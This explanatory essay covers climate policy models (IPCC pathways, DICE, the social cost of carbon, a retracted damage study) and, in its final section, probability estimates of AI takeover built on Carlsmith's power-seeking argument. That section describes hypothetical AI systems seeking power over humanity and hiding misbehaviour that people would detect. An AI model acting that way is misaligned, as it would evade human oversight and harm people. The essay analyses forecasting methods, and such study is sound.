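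The 2018 report estimated that the world could emit another 580 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C. If emissions fall in a straight line from 42 billion tonnes a year to zero, they average 21 billion tonnes a year, so the 580 billion tonnes would last about 28 years, until roughly 2045. This calculation comes close to the report's date for net-zero emissions, around 2050, without an energy model. The IAMs were needed for the harder question of which power stations, cars and farms would have to change, and critics have focused on their answers to it.

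### The dispute over carbon removal

All the pathways in the 2018 report that keep warming close to 1.5°C remove between 100 billion and a trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air over the century. Many rely on burning crops or wood for energy and burying the resulting carbon dioxide, a method known as BECCS. In the most extreme of the report's four illustrative pathways, BECCS removes almost 1,200 billion tonnes by 2100, about 28 years of emissions at the 2018 rate. The energy crops in that pathway cover about 7 million square kilometers in 2050, nearly the area of Australia. In the early 2020s, BECCS and other new methods were removing only around a million tonnes a year.

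These numbers are so large partly because many IAMs discount future costs. Suppose that removing a tonne of carbon dioxide will cost $500 in sixty years. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, that is equivalent to about $27 today, which favours emitting the tonne now and removing it later. At 2 percent, the same removal is equivalent to about $152, which makes cutting emissions now much more attractive. The choice of discount rate is partly ethical, and few politicians who quoted the pathways would have known about it.

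In *Science* in 2016, the climate researchers Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters called reliance on future carbon dioxide removal an unjust gamble, because if the technology fails, later generations will face the warming anyway and the poorest will suffer most. Others criticized the modelers for leaving out alternatives, since almost every pathway assumed continued economic growth, even in rich countries, and many kept large income gaps between rich and poor regions. Governments looking for ways to limit warming to 1.5°C saw the pathways that a fairly small group of modeling teams had chosen to compute.

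The modelers replied that a pathway describes one way to meet a target under stated assumptions, and is neither a forecast nor advice. As governments delay, pathways without large removals become harder to find. The modelers could also point to the first of the four illustrative pathways, which uses no BECCS but still needs new forests. Arnulf Grubler and his colleagues built it by assuming that better devices and services cut the world's energy use by about a third by 2050, even as living standards rise.

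The modelers are right about the logic, and the 2018 report did show the alternatives side by side, but the critics were right that the design was flawed. Most teams had set a target for 2100 and let the model determine the path, which encouraged pathways that exceeded the target and removed carbon afterward. Joeri Rogelj, who had helped lead the chapter on pathways, conceded much of this in *Nature* in 2019. He and his colleagues proposed that modelers instead fix peak warming and decide separately how much carbon to remove after the peak.

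The report's ranges can also be mistaken for margins of error. The middle half of its pathways reach net zero between 2045 and 2055, but that range depends on which teams submitted pathways and how many each submitted. New Zealand's methane target shows how easily such a range can end up in law.

### Governments and the seventh assessment

Governments agree on the outline of each IPCC report before scientists write it, and they comment on drafts. At the final meeting, delegates go through the summary sentence by sentence. Every country has to accept the wording, but the scientists can refuse changes that contradict the underlying chapters. This makes the summaries cautious and sometimes clumsy, but a government that has approved a finding cannot easily dismiss it as somebody else's opinion. This helps explain how a table of model results reached the British Parliament within nine months.

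The seventh assessment cycle, which began in July 2023, shows the drawback of that arrangement. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the standoff, governments took seven months to agree on a timeline for the first assessment, but they have now failed at six meetings in a row to agree on one for the seventh. They mainly disagree about whether all three working group reports should appear before the "global stocktake", a review of progress under the Paris Agreement that ends at a climate summit in late 2028.

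Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want the reports in time. *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026) lists Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya among the countries resisting a faster schedule, which they argue would weaken the science and make it harder for poorer countries to take part. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) notes that the IPCC chose its authors only in August 2025, which would leave them less than three years. IISD, a research institute that reports on the talks, found governments in both camps citing the need to include more authors and officials from developing countries. This suggests the complaint about time is not just a pretext, although some of the countries making it export a lot of oil.

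The IPCC has also been short of money. Table.Media's *IPCC* (2026) reported that the American withdrawal had put the budget under heavy pressure by March 2026. The October meeting in Addis Ababa ended without a budget or a timeline for the reports, which Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, called a "profound disappointment", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). Skea had said that the reports could be ready by the end of 2028 only if governments settled the timeline before the end of 2026. On December 4, 2026, governments agreed on a budget for 2027 but put off the timeline to a meeting in Singapore in March 2027. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, called the IPCC's announcement of the deal "optimistic", even "misleading", according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). He said the work could go on, but under very difficult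 conditions.

Meanwhile, the scientists are writing, and the IPCC (2025) announced that authors from all three groups were due to hold their first joint meeting in Paris in December 2025. Governments have also agreed on the contents of an IPCC report, due in 2027, on methods for counting carbon removal, so that countries can record in their national accounts the removal that the 2018 pathways assumed they would carry out.

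## Cost-benefit climate models and the price of carbon

The IPCC's emissions pathways take a temperature limit as given. Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, built DICE around 1990 to work out what the limit should be. The model expresses the costs of cutting emissions and the damage from warming in dollars, then looks for the policy that leaves people best off in the long run. Such models also estimate the social cost of carbon, which is the dollar value of the harm from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. American regulators began using that number in 2008, and two administrations have since rejected it.

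### How DICE works

Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, describe the current version. It treats the world as one economy that makes a single good. In each five-year step, labor, machines and technology determine output, and people consume some of it and invest the rest. Production causes emissions, which policy can cut by a chosen percentage. The remaining emissions add carbon to the air, and the planet warms after a delay. Warming then destroys part of the output, which leaves less to consume or invest in the next step:

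net output = (1 − abatement cost) × (1 − damage) × gross output

The damage term comes from a very short equation. A working paper with the same title, which Barrage and Nordhaus (2023) circulated a year earlier, gives its coefficient:

Ω = 0.003467 × T²

Here Ω is the share of output lost and T is the warming since 1765 in degrees Celsius. At 3°C the loss is 0.003467 × 9, or 3.1 percent. About half of that comes from a survey of published studies, which generally leave out extreme weather, lost species and social unrest. Another percentage point comes from a study of tipping points, and the modelers added the last half point to allow for whatever is missing.

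Each further cut in emissions costs more than the last. By the working paper's formula, halving emissions in 2020 would have cost just under 2 percent of output, and eliminating them 11 percent. A computer tries different paths of saving and emissions cuts until it finds the one with the highest total welfare. Solving eleven scenarios, each covering 500 years, takes 12 seconds on a good PC.

Under current policies, the published version projects 3.6°C of warming by 2100 and a loss of 4.4 percent of output that year. The optimal policy allows 2.6°C, down from about 3.5°C in Nordhaus's 2016 version, mainly because the damage coefficient has almost doubled. Compared with current policies, the optimal policy is worth $120 trillion in today's terms, and holding warming to 2°C is worth $107 trillion. The difference is about 0.2 percent of the value of all future consumption, so even a modest allowance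 for damage that the model omits would make 2°C the better choice.

The first version of the model, from 1992, was almost exactly right about the temperature in 2015, but its economic projections have held up less well. It projected world output of $109 trillion in 2100, while the 2023 working paper projects $774 trillion. Part of the gap comes from a change in how the modelers convert currencies, but Barrage and Nordhaus call the history of these projections "a complete disaster".

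### Discounting and the Stern Review

Most of the harm from a ton of carbon dioxide lies decades or centuries ahead, so the result depends on how much future harm counts now. DICE uses a rule named after the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey:

r = ρ + φ × g

The discount rate r is the percentage by which a dollar of consumption loses value for each year of delay. The pure rate of time preference, ρ, is how much less a person's welfare counts for each year further in the future that they live. The growth rate of consumption per person is g, and φ measures how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If φ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and if φ is 1.5, it is worth about a third as much.

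In the working paper, ρ is 1 percent and φ is 1.5. With growth of 2 percent a year, r is 1 + 1.5 × 2, or 4 percent, close to the paper's average for this century. The 2006 review led by the economist Nicholas Stern for the British government used a ρ of 0.1 percent, a φ of 1 and growth of 1.3 percent, which gives an r of 1.4 percent.

Suppose that warming will do $1 trillion of damage in 100 years. At a discount rate of r, the present value of that damage is $1 trillion ÷ (1 + r)¹⁰⁰. At 4 percent, that is about $20 billion. At Stern's rate of 1.4 percent, it is about $250 billion, so someone using his rate would spend more than twelve times as much today to prevent the same damage. Some of this gap comes from different growth forecasts. If Stern had assumed growth of 2 percent, his rate would have been 2.1 percent and the present value would be about $125 billion.

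The Stern Review concluded that unchecked climate change would cost the equivalent of at least 5 percent of consumption every year, forever, and that avoiding the worst of it would cost about 1 percent of output. It recommended deep emissions cuts starting at once, to stabilize greenhouse gases at a level that would eventually warm the planet by roughly 2 to 3°C. Nordhaus recommended small cuts at first and larger ones later.

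Running DICE at different discount rates shows how much of the dispute the discount rate explains. In the working paper, the best policy allows 3.0°C of warming by 2100 at a constant rate of 5 percent, 2.2°C at 2 percent and just under 1.9°C at 1 percent. In the published version, the social cost of carbon rises from $32 to $485 a ton as the rate falls from 5 percent to 1 percent. Damage estimates also matter, and Stern's were larger, partly because he included the risk of abrupt changes in the climate. If damages at 3°C are 9 percent of output, as one rival survey suggests, instead of DICE's 3.1 percent, the best policy allows only 1.9°C even with DICE's own discounting.

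The disagreement about ρ and φ is largely ethical. Nordhaus chooses values that reproduce market returns, because he thinks society shouldn't put money into climate policy if other investments would leave descendants better off. Stern thought it wrong to count people for less because they are born later. At a ρ of 1 percent, the welfare of someone living a century from now counts 37 percent as much as ours. Stern has the better case on ρ, because market returns measure what living people demand for postponing their own consumption and are little evidence of what they owe to strangers. His φ is harder to defend because, as the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta pointed out, combining it with a ρ near zero implies that people today should save an absurdly large share of their income for much richer descendants.

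Stern set ρ at 0.1 percent rather than zero because future people might never exist. The 0.1 percent is his estimate of the yearly chance that humanity dies out, which comes to nearly 10 percent over a century. He had almost no evidence for this figure, and few readers of his climate policy report would have noticed that it contained an estimate of extinction risk.

### The social cost of carbon in American law

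American agencies began to price carbon after a federal appeals court reviewed fuel-efficiency standards for vehicles. Regulators had counted the avoided emissions as worth nothing. The judges accepted that estimates varied widely but held that the value was certainly not zero. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started using the number after the court's 2008 ruling, and the Obama administration set up a working group in 2009 to agree on one for the whole government. The group ran DICE and two similar models, PAGE and FUND. The government's main estimates since then, in dollars of slightly different years, are:

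| Year | Dollars per ton of CO₂ | Discount rate | Damage counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 21 | 3% | Worldwide |
| 2019 | 1 to 8 | 7% to 3% | United States only |
| 2021 | 51 | 3% | Worldwide |
| 2023 | 190 | 2% | Worldwide |
| 2025 | No official value | – | – |

Suppose a rule would cut emissions by 10 million tons a year and cost $1 billion a year. At $190 a ton, the climate benefit is $1.9 billion, nearly twice the cost. At $51, it is $510 million, so the rule needs other benefits, such as cleaner air, to justify it. At the 2019 values, it is at most $80 million. The Congressional Research Service notes that the lower estimates contributed to several decisions to repeal or weaken earlier rules.

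The first Trump administration reached $1 without new climate science, by using similar models, ignoring damage outside the United States and applying discount rates from general guidance on regulation written in 2003. Research played a larger part in the rise from $51 to $190. The National Academies had recommended a new approach in 2017, and *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, by Kevin Rennert and colleagues (2022), followed it to reach $185, with a range from $44 to $413. But the discount rate also fell from 3 to 2 percent, which by itself doubles the figure in DICE.

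Congress never set a social cost of carbon by law, so each president could replace the previous one's estimate. On January 20, 2025, Donald Trump signed an order, *Unleashing American Energy* (2025), that disbanded the working group and withdrew its estimates. That May, Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, issued *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025). He expected the cases in which agencies would need to put a dollar value on emissions to be "few to none". He told even agencies that had to count tons of emissions not to convert them into dollars, because he considered the uncertainties "too great" and thought the result would mislead the public. Chemnick (2025) reported in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon* that the guidance revoked the $190 figure.

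By 2026 the dispute had moved from the price of carbon to whether the EPA may regulate greenhouse gases at all. In February the agency repealed its 2009 finding that these gases endanger the public, along with all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. The EPA (2026) announced savings of more than $1.3 trillion, but E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback* found that the repeal's costs exceeded those savings in the agency's own cost-benefit analysis. The law firm Davis Polk expects the lawsuits to reach the Supreme Court.

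The repeal went ahead despite an unfavorable cost-benefit result. So although the social cost of carbon influenced decisions while officials wanted to use it, it was never as powerful as its supporters or opponents expected.

### Pindyck's and Weitzman's objections

Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, had objected to the models' uncertainty long before Clark did. In *Climate Change Policy* (2013), he called them "close to useless as tools for policy analysis". In *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (2015), he called that description generous, because the models create an illusion of knowledge that can fool policymakers.

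He makes three main charges. First, a modeler can get almost any social cost of carbon by choosing the discount rate. He contrasts Nordhaus's 2011 estimate of $11 with the more than $200 implied by Stern's policies, and argues that once people agree on the rate they hardly need a model. (The Stern Review's own figure for a world without climate policy was about $85, still almost eight times Nordhaus's.) Second, the damage function has no basis in theory or data. Third, people can learn nothing from the models about a climate catastrophe, which he considers the main reason for strict policy.

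The second charge is too strong for moderate warming, where DICE now draws on published studies, but it is right for extreme warming. DICE's equation gives a loss of 12.5 percent at 6°C. An economy growing at 2 percent a year makes that up in less than seven years, so by this equation a world hotter than any humans have lived in would be a minor setback. Barrage and Nordhaus warn that they have very little evidence for the equation above 4°C. In 2012 the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman proposed a different curve, which gives almost the same loss as the current DICE at 3°C but 50 percent at 6°C, so modelers could not use experience of moderate warming to choose between the two.

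Pindyck argues that assigning probabilities to the parameters and running a Monte Carlo simulation doesn't solve this, because the modeler has to invent the probabilities too. He took three plausible distributions for future warming with the same average and spread, and found that they implied very different payments to avoid it. He also compares the models with those behind *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 book that predicted economic collapse as resources ran out. He thinks people trusted the book's weak economic argument because it came from a computer. Nordhaus was one of the economists who exposed those models' weaknesses at the time.

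Weitzman went further in 2009, arguing that catastrophe could dominate the calculation. A distribution has a fat tail if the probabilities of extreme outcomes shrink slowly. Suppose there is one chance in 10 that consumption falls to a tenth of its present level, one in 100 that it falls to a hundredth, one in 1,000 that it falls to a thousandth, and so on. If φ is 2, each further tenfold drop makes the welfare loss about ten times as large but is a tenth as likely, so every step adds about the same amount to the expected loss, and the total grows without limit. A modeler who stops at a thousandth gets about half the expected loss of one who stops at a millionth. With a thin tail, such as that of a bell curve, the probabilities fall so fast that the stopping point hardly matters.

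Weitzman argued that a cost-benefit result depends on how the modeler limits the worst case, usually without saying so. He didn't conclude that society should spend everything it has on the climate. Nordhaus replied that the theorem requires losses of welfare to grow without bound as consumption approaches zero, and that people do not behave as though a tiny chance of ruin were infinitely bad. That reply rebuts the infinite total, but Weitzman's weaker point still holds because the modeler has to choose some finite limit. The same problem arises with the other dangers Weitzman listed as comparable, which included asteroids, pandemics and runaway computer systems. A method that justifies unlimited spending on each of them can't rank them.

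Defenders of the models reply that governments will use some number anyway. An agency that leaves climate damage out of its calculations in effect values it at zero, as the judges noted in the vehicle case. Clark's memo shows the danger in Pindyck's argument. Both men complained that the dollar figures hide deep uncertainty, but Pindyck thought uncertainty about catastrophe could justify strict policy, while Clark used uncertainty as a reason not to count climate damage at all.

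Pindyck offers a replacement. He would ask experts for the probabilities of a few disasters and for the emissions cuts needed to prevent them. In his example, output 50 years from now has a 20 percent chance of being 10 percent lower, a 10 percent chance of being 30 percent lower, and a 5 percent chance of being 50 percent lower. The expected loss is 7.5 percent of output. Dividing the present value of avoiding that loss by the tons of emissions to be cut gives a social cost of carbon. This method is easier to understand than DICE and focuses on catastrophe, but it depends even more on opinion. It also remains sensitive to the discount rate: over 50 years, lowering the rate from 4 percent to 1.4 percent multiplies the result by about 3.5.

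The other main defense of explicit models is that people can find and correct their mistakes. DICE offers some support for this. When Barrage and Nordhaus reran the 1992 version, it gave a social cost of carbon of $18, compared with $66 in the latest version, and much of the increase reflects better evidence on damages. But thirty years is a long time to wait for a correction, and a recent case provides a harder test of this defense.

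### The retracted estimate of climate damage

In April 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research published a study in *Nature*. They tried to supply the evidence Pindyck said was missing. Using about 40 years of weather and income records from more than 1,600 regions, they estimated how heat and rainfall affect growth, then applied the results to future climates. They projected that climate change would cut the world's income by 19 percent by 2049, compared with no further warming. Scimex's *Climate change is set to drop the world's income by 19%* repeated their claim that this was six times the cost of meeting the Paris targets.

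DICE's equation gives a loss of about 1.6 percent at the warming its modelers expect by 2050. The definitions of loss differ somewhat, but the gap between this figure and Kotz and colleagues' estimate comes mainly from how long the damage lasts. In DICE, warming reduces output in the year it occurs, with some lasting effect through lower investment. Kotz and colleagues estimated from their data how long a bad year continues to slow growth, and small losses of growth accumulate.

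Two published critiques followed in August 2025. Economists including Solomon Hsiang found that Uzbekistan's records disproportionately influenced the global result. The Potsdam Institute's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) explains that the country's figures for 1995 to 1999 used market exchange rates instead of rates that adjust for local prices. The later figures came from a different source, so incomes appeared to jump between 1999 and 2000. According to Retraction Watch (2025), the critics noted that the study's projected loss of 62 percent by 2100 was about three times larger than similar estimates, but matched them more closely once they removed Uzbekistan.

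The other critic, Christof Schötz, showed that the study had understated its uncertainty. Neighboring regions have similar weather and trade with each other, so 1,600 regions provide much less information than 1,600 independent cases. If the regions behaved like 100 independent blocks of 16, the true margin of error would be four times the calculated one. Treating linked failures as independent had caused the same kind of error in reactor studies.

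Kotz and his colleagues accepted most of this. Their revised estimate for mid-century was 17 percent, with a likely range of 6 to 31 percent instead of 11 to 29. They stressed that the central figure had barely moved, but they had corrected the data and added new statistical controls at the same time, so the small net change doesn't show that the error was small. Schötz said the new range still didn't account for strong correlations between distant regions with linked economies. *Nature* judged the changes too large for a correction, and the three scientists retracted the paper on December 3, 2025. They took full responsibility in the Potsdam Institute's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) and said they would submit a new version.

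By then, the Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and financial supervisors, had used the study to update its published scenarios of how climate change could affect the economy, as the EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* describes. Researchers had cited the paper 168 times. Pielke (2025), in *A Huge Retraction, the Usual Playbook, and Reason for Optimism*, complains that *Nature* took more than 18 months to retract it after first learning of its flaws. Pielke is a longtime critic of alarming climate research, but the retraction took four months even counting from the published critiques.

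The case supports the claim that explicit models can be corrected. Critics could trace a worldwide estimate to five years of figures from one country because they had the data and the method. Nobody could have done that with an expert's opinion that warming will cost a fifth of the world's income. But the correction came too late for the central banks, which needed a number and adopted a new estimate far above most earlier ones before other economists had finished checking it. They could have limited the harm by running their scenarios with several damage functions and showing how far the results differed.

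## Probability trees for AI takeover

Many attempts to quantify the risk of an AI takeover start from a model that Joe Carlsmith wrote at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. His estimate contains no data, unlike the Potsdam Institute's estimate of climate damage, where economists used the data to find the fault. But anyone who disagrees with Carlsmith's estimate can change one of its six numbers and see how the result changes.

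### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimates the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070 and ruin its long-term prospects. He considers only systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power (such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from power over people. He calls these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

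Such a system might seek power as a means to some other goal. Carlsmith contrasts this with radioactive contamination from a nuclear accident, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread and can't outwit the people containing it.

Each probability in his argument assumes that all the earlier premises are true:

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
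| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
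| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The third and fifth premises reduce the total most. On the third, Carlsmith expects a completely safe APS system to be very hard to build, because developers select systems for their behavior in training and do not directly control their aims. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it actually meets, and he thinks ordinary testing would catch many problems. On the fifth, he points out that $1 trillion in damage is equivalent to about six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of the end of human control. Governments could still ban products or agree on international limits.

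Carlsmith calls his estimate "highly-unstable". It moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood, and it ranged from about 1 to 40 percent when he tried low and high values for every premise. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

Small changes to several premises can produce a revision of that size. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five raises the product from 5.1 to 12 percent, and subtracting ten points from each lowers it to 1.8 percent. Ten points is a small difference of opinion about events that nobody has seen. The same change has a larger proportional effect on a premise with a lower starting probability. Raising the third premise from 40 to 50 percent increases the product by a quarter, while raising the second from 80 to 90 percent increases it by an eighth.

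### What the reviewers disagreed about

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for their own probabilities and published answers from twelve of them. Six put the overall risk at 2 percent or less. The philosopher David Thorstad, who was skeptical that AI systems could disempower people permanently, gave the lowest figure. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 forecast, gave one of the highest. The table also includes Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, the philosopher David Wallace, and an anonymous software engineer. The last row gives the combined May 2023 view of superforecasters recruited by the company Good Judgment. All figures are percentages.

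| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 2 |
| Anonymous engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Superforecasters | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 1 |

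Wallace and the engineer both arrived at 2 percent, but they agree about very little. Wallace doubts that APS systems will be feasible by 2070, but thinks disaster is likely if people do build unsafe ones. The engineer is almost sure that APS systems will be feasible by then, but thinks there is only an even chance of strong incentives to build them, and expects early failures to prompt corrections before the damage reaches $1 trillion. If APS systems became feasible next year, Wallace should become much more worried, while the engineer's estimate would hardly change, a difference that the two totals don't show.

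The highest estimate came from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of AI takeover. Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, used a three-premise version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix. The premises are that APS systems will be feasible, that safe ones will be much harder to build than unsafe ones, and that unsafe ones will then cause an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith assigned these premises probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, which again multiply to about 5 percent. Soares assigned 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to about 77 percent, nearly four million times Thorstad's figure.

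Soares and Carlsmith disagree partly because Soares expects dangerous abilities to appear more suddenly. He expects an AI system to be able to kill everyone once it can design something like self-spreading nanomachines. He thinks that ability will arrive abruptly, because understanding 90 percent of how such a machine works doesn't yield a machine with 90 percent of the effect. Carlsmith replied that the first airplanes flew only hundreds of feet, and that it took years of gradual improvement before one could cross the Atlantic. Much of Carlsmith's optimism about the fourth and fifth premises depends on the warnings that gradual progress would give people.

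The airplane example is reasonable evidence about how technologies improve, but weaker evidence about how much warning people will get. As Carlsmith's own report explains, a more capable system can better predict which misbehavior people will detect, so visible failures could become rarer even if the underlying problem remains.

### The multiple-stage objection

Soares suspected that even 77 percent was too low, partly because he had reached it by multiplying. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, had described the problem several years earlier in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. His main example came from the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50 percent chance, and concluded that Trump's chance was about 2 percent. By March 2016 Trump had passed four. His chance of passing the other two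 was then 25 percent on Silver's numbers, but 74 percent on prediction markets.

One of the three mistakes Yudkowsky identifies is that people fail to imagine how much they would have learned by the time the later stages arrived. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careful or careless with AI, and that Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises each have a 10 percent chance of being true in a careful world and a 90 percent chance in a careless one. Each premise then has a 50 percent chance overall, and a forecaster who simply multiplies the two gets 25 percent. But if the fourth premise comes true, the world is probably careless, which raises the chance of the fifth to 82 percent. The chance that both are true is therefore 41 percent.

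The second mistake is to leave out other routes to the same outcome. The third is to avoid extreme probabilities. If an outcome requires six steps, each with a true probability of 95 percent, it has a 74 percent chance of happening. A forecaster who cautiously gives each step 80 percent gets 26 percent, and one who splits the same event into twelve steps at 80 percent gets 7 percent.

Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, defended the method after Yudkowsky used Kaufman's estimate of the odds that cryonics would work as an especially bad example. Kaufman had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps, and had said so in a footnote. He agreed that it is very hard to imagine being surprised several times in a row. But he pointed out that businesses routinely estimate how many visitors will become customers by multiplying the rate at each step, and argued that this works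 much better than guessing the total. Silver's forecast is also only one case, and unlikely events sometimes happen.

Carlsmith anticipated the objection and answered that an argument with few premises can hide how many conditions must hold for its conclusion to be true. He also conceded that his total is a lower bound, since people might deploy an unsafe system by accident or build one out of curiosity, and suggested adding a percentage point or two for such cases.

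The reviews contain some evidence on who is right, because several people gave an overall estimate that differs from the product of their own answers. Kokotajlo's six numbers multiply to 44 percent, but he put the risk at 65 percent. The superforecasters' combined answers multiply to 0.2 percent, while their overall figure was 1 percent. Part of that gap may be an artifact, since the product of a group's medians can differ from the median of its members' products. One superforecaster gave six answers that multiply to 0.4 percent and an overall estimate of 15 percent. In all three cases the overall estimate is higher than the product, as Yudkowsky predicted. We can't tell from this which is closer to the truth, but someone whose two answers differ by a factor of nearly 40 has reason to rethink both.

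The argument resumed after Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog multiplied the probabilities of five stages. He gave a 90 percent chance that people build superintelligent agents, 30 percent that ordinary training leaves them misaligned, 30 percent that better methods fail too, 40 percent that nobody stops them after a near miss, and 80 percent that they can then overpower humanity. The product is 2.6 percent. He knew of the objection and said he had estimated each stage on the assumption that the earlier safeguards had failed.

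In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a MIRI researcher replied that this is much easier to say than to do. The researcher also objected that the estimate omits some routes to catastrophe, though Bentham's Bulldog had considered one of them, deliberate misuse of AI, separately. He put that risk at 8 percent, about three times his 2.6 percent for takeover, so quoting only the takeover figure leaves out most of what worries him.

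The bias can also run the other way and overstate the risk. The same reply gives the example of a forecaster who says that humanity must survive superintelligence in 2026, then in 2027, and so on, and who cautiously puts the chance of survival at 99 percent each year. Over a century, that implies a 63 percent chance of extinction. Soares thinks survival needs many things to go right, so he would rather multiply the probabilities of successes than of failures. Cautious, middling numbers would bias his version just as much, by making survival look too unlikely.

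Another approach is to list whole scenarios and add up the probabilities of the bad ones. *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*, a table compiled by the research group AI Impacts, includes an example from the forecaster Peter Wildeford. His bad AI scenarios for this century sum to about 25 percent. Rogue AI systems account for 14 points, people using AI to seize the world for about 4, and the abuse of animals or digital minds for 7. Adding scenarios deals with the missing routes, but each scenario's probability is a single guess, without separate estimates for the steps leading to it.

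Yudkowsky's objection is a good reason to distrust a low product but not to stop multiplying, because it is a theorem that the probability of several events all occurring is the product of their conditional probabilities. The errors come from people's estimates of those probabilities, and a forecaster who refuses to write the estimates down makes the same errors with no way to notice them.

### Joining the tree to other arguments

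The MTAIR project put Carlsmith's tree into Analytica, modeling software that displays a calculation as a diagram of linked boxes. Users can set the six probabilities with sliders or select any reviewer's numbers. They can also fit a distribution to all the reviewers' numbers. In one such run, half of the distribution lay below a 1 percent risk and a tenth above 15 percent.

The team then added outside views, the forecasters' term for judging an argument by how similar arguments have fared. Predictions of human extinction have been wrong so far, and futurists have a mixed record, but more intelligent species have often displaced less intelligent ones. The user turns these considerations into a rough probability and decides how much weight to give it. Suppose the tree gives 5 percent, the outside views give 1 percent, and the user gives the tree three times as much weight. An ordinary weighted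 average is then 4 percent.

Averaging combines the two kinds of argument only loosely. If people usually respond to warnings better than pessimists expect, that should lower the probabilities of the fourth and fifth premises in particular, but the model lowers only the final probability. The team admitted that it saw no deep way to merge the two kinds of argument. Averaging may also count some doubts twice, because Carlsmith wrote that he had already tried to allow for such considerations in his six probabilities.

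When project members took the model to a workshop, participants found problems with its structure. A loss of control might never pass through a stage of $1 trillion in damage, for example if people willingly handed over power to AI systems that seemed safe and gained resources legally. Carlsmith's third premise also doesn't specify whether other developers have built safe systems, which could help contain the unsafe ones, so anyone estimating the later premises has to average over very different worlds. Participants suggested splitting that premise in two and replacing "advanced capability" with measurable skills, such as hacking.

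Definitions also caused trouble. Most forecasts of AI progress concern "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) or "transformative AI", and neither means the same as an APS system, so a modeler can't simply use those forecasts for the first premise. The superforecasters gave APS systems an 80 percent chance by 2070 and AGI only 40 percent. The two answers are compatible in principle, but it is hard to believe that the definitions justify so large a gap. Climate modelers avoid this problem by agreeing on names and units before they exchange results.

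Building such models by hand is also slow. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* estimates that MTAIR's method took 200 to 400 hours of expert time per argument, and each model began to go out of date once it was finished. That text is part of a thesis on a proposed successor, AMTAIR, in which a language model finds the claims in a document, arranges them by what causes what, and then adds probabilities. The result is a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which each variable's probability depends on those pointing to it. Such a network can include shared causes and alternative routes, which a single chain like Carlsmith's leaves out.

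The thesis also contains errors of a kind that automation could make more common. Its summary of Carlsmith lists premises he did not use, with probabilities of 80, 95, 40, 65, 50 and 65 percent. These multiply to 6.4 percent, but the summary gives the total as 5. A sample network assigns a 20 percent chance to human disempowerment, a 95 percent chance of catastrophe if that happens, and a 5 percent chance of catastrophe overall, although the first two figures imply about 19 percent. Software could catch the bad arithmetic, but it would still take someone who has read Carlsmith to notice that the premises are not his.

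### Bates's two analyses

Bates, who posts as Froolow, tested both kinds of uncertainty in Carlsmith's model. His first analysis was the Monte Carlo simulation, in which his choice of average lowered the headline risk to 1.6 percent.

The MTAIR team reproduced the effect. As they widened the uncertainty around each of Carlsmith's probability estimates, the median fell from 5 percent to about 0.75 percent, while the mean barely moved. When they considered the reverse case, in which survival requires several successes, the same widening made catastrophe look more likely. Greater uncertainty can't make the world both safer and more dangerous, so the shift must come from how the question is framed.

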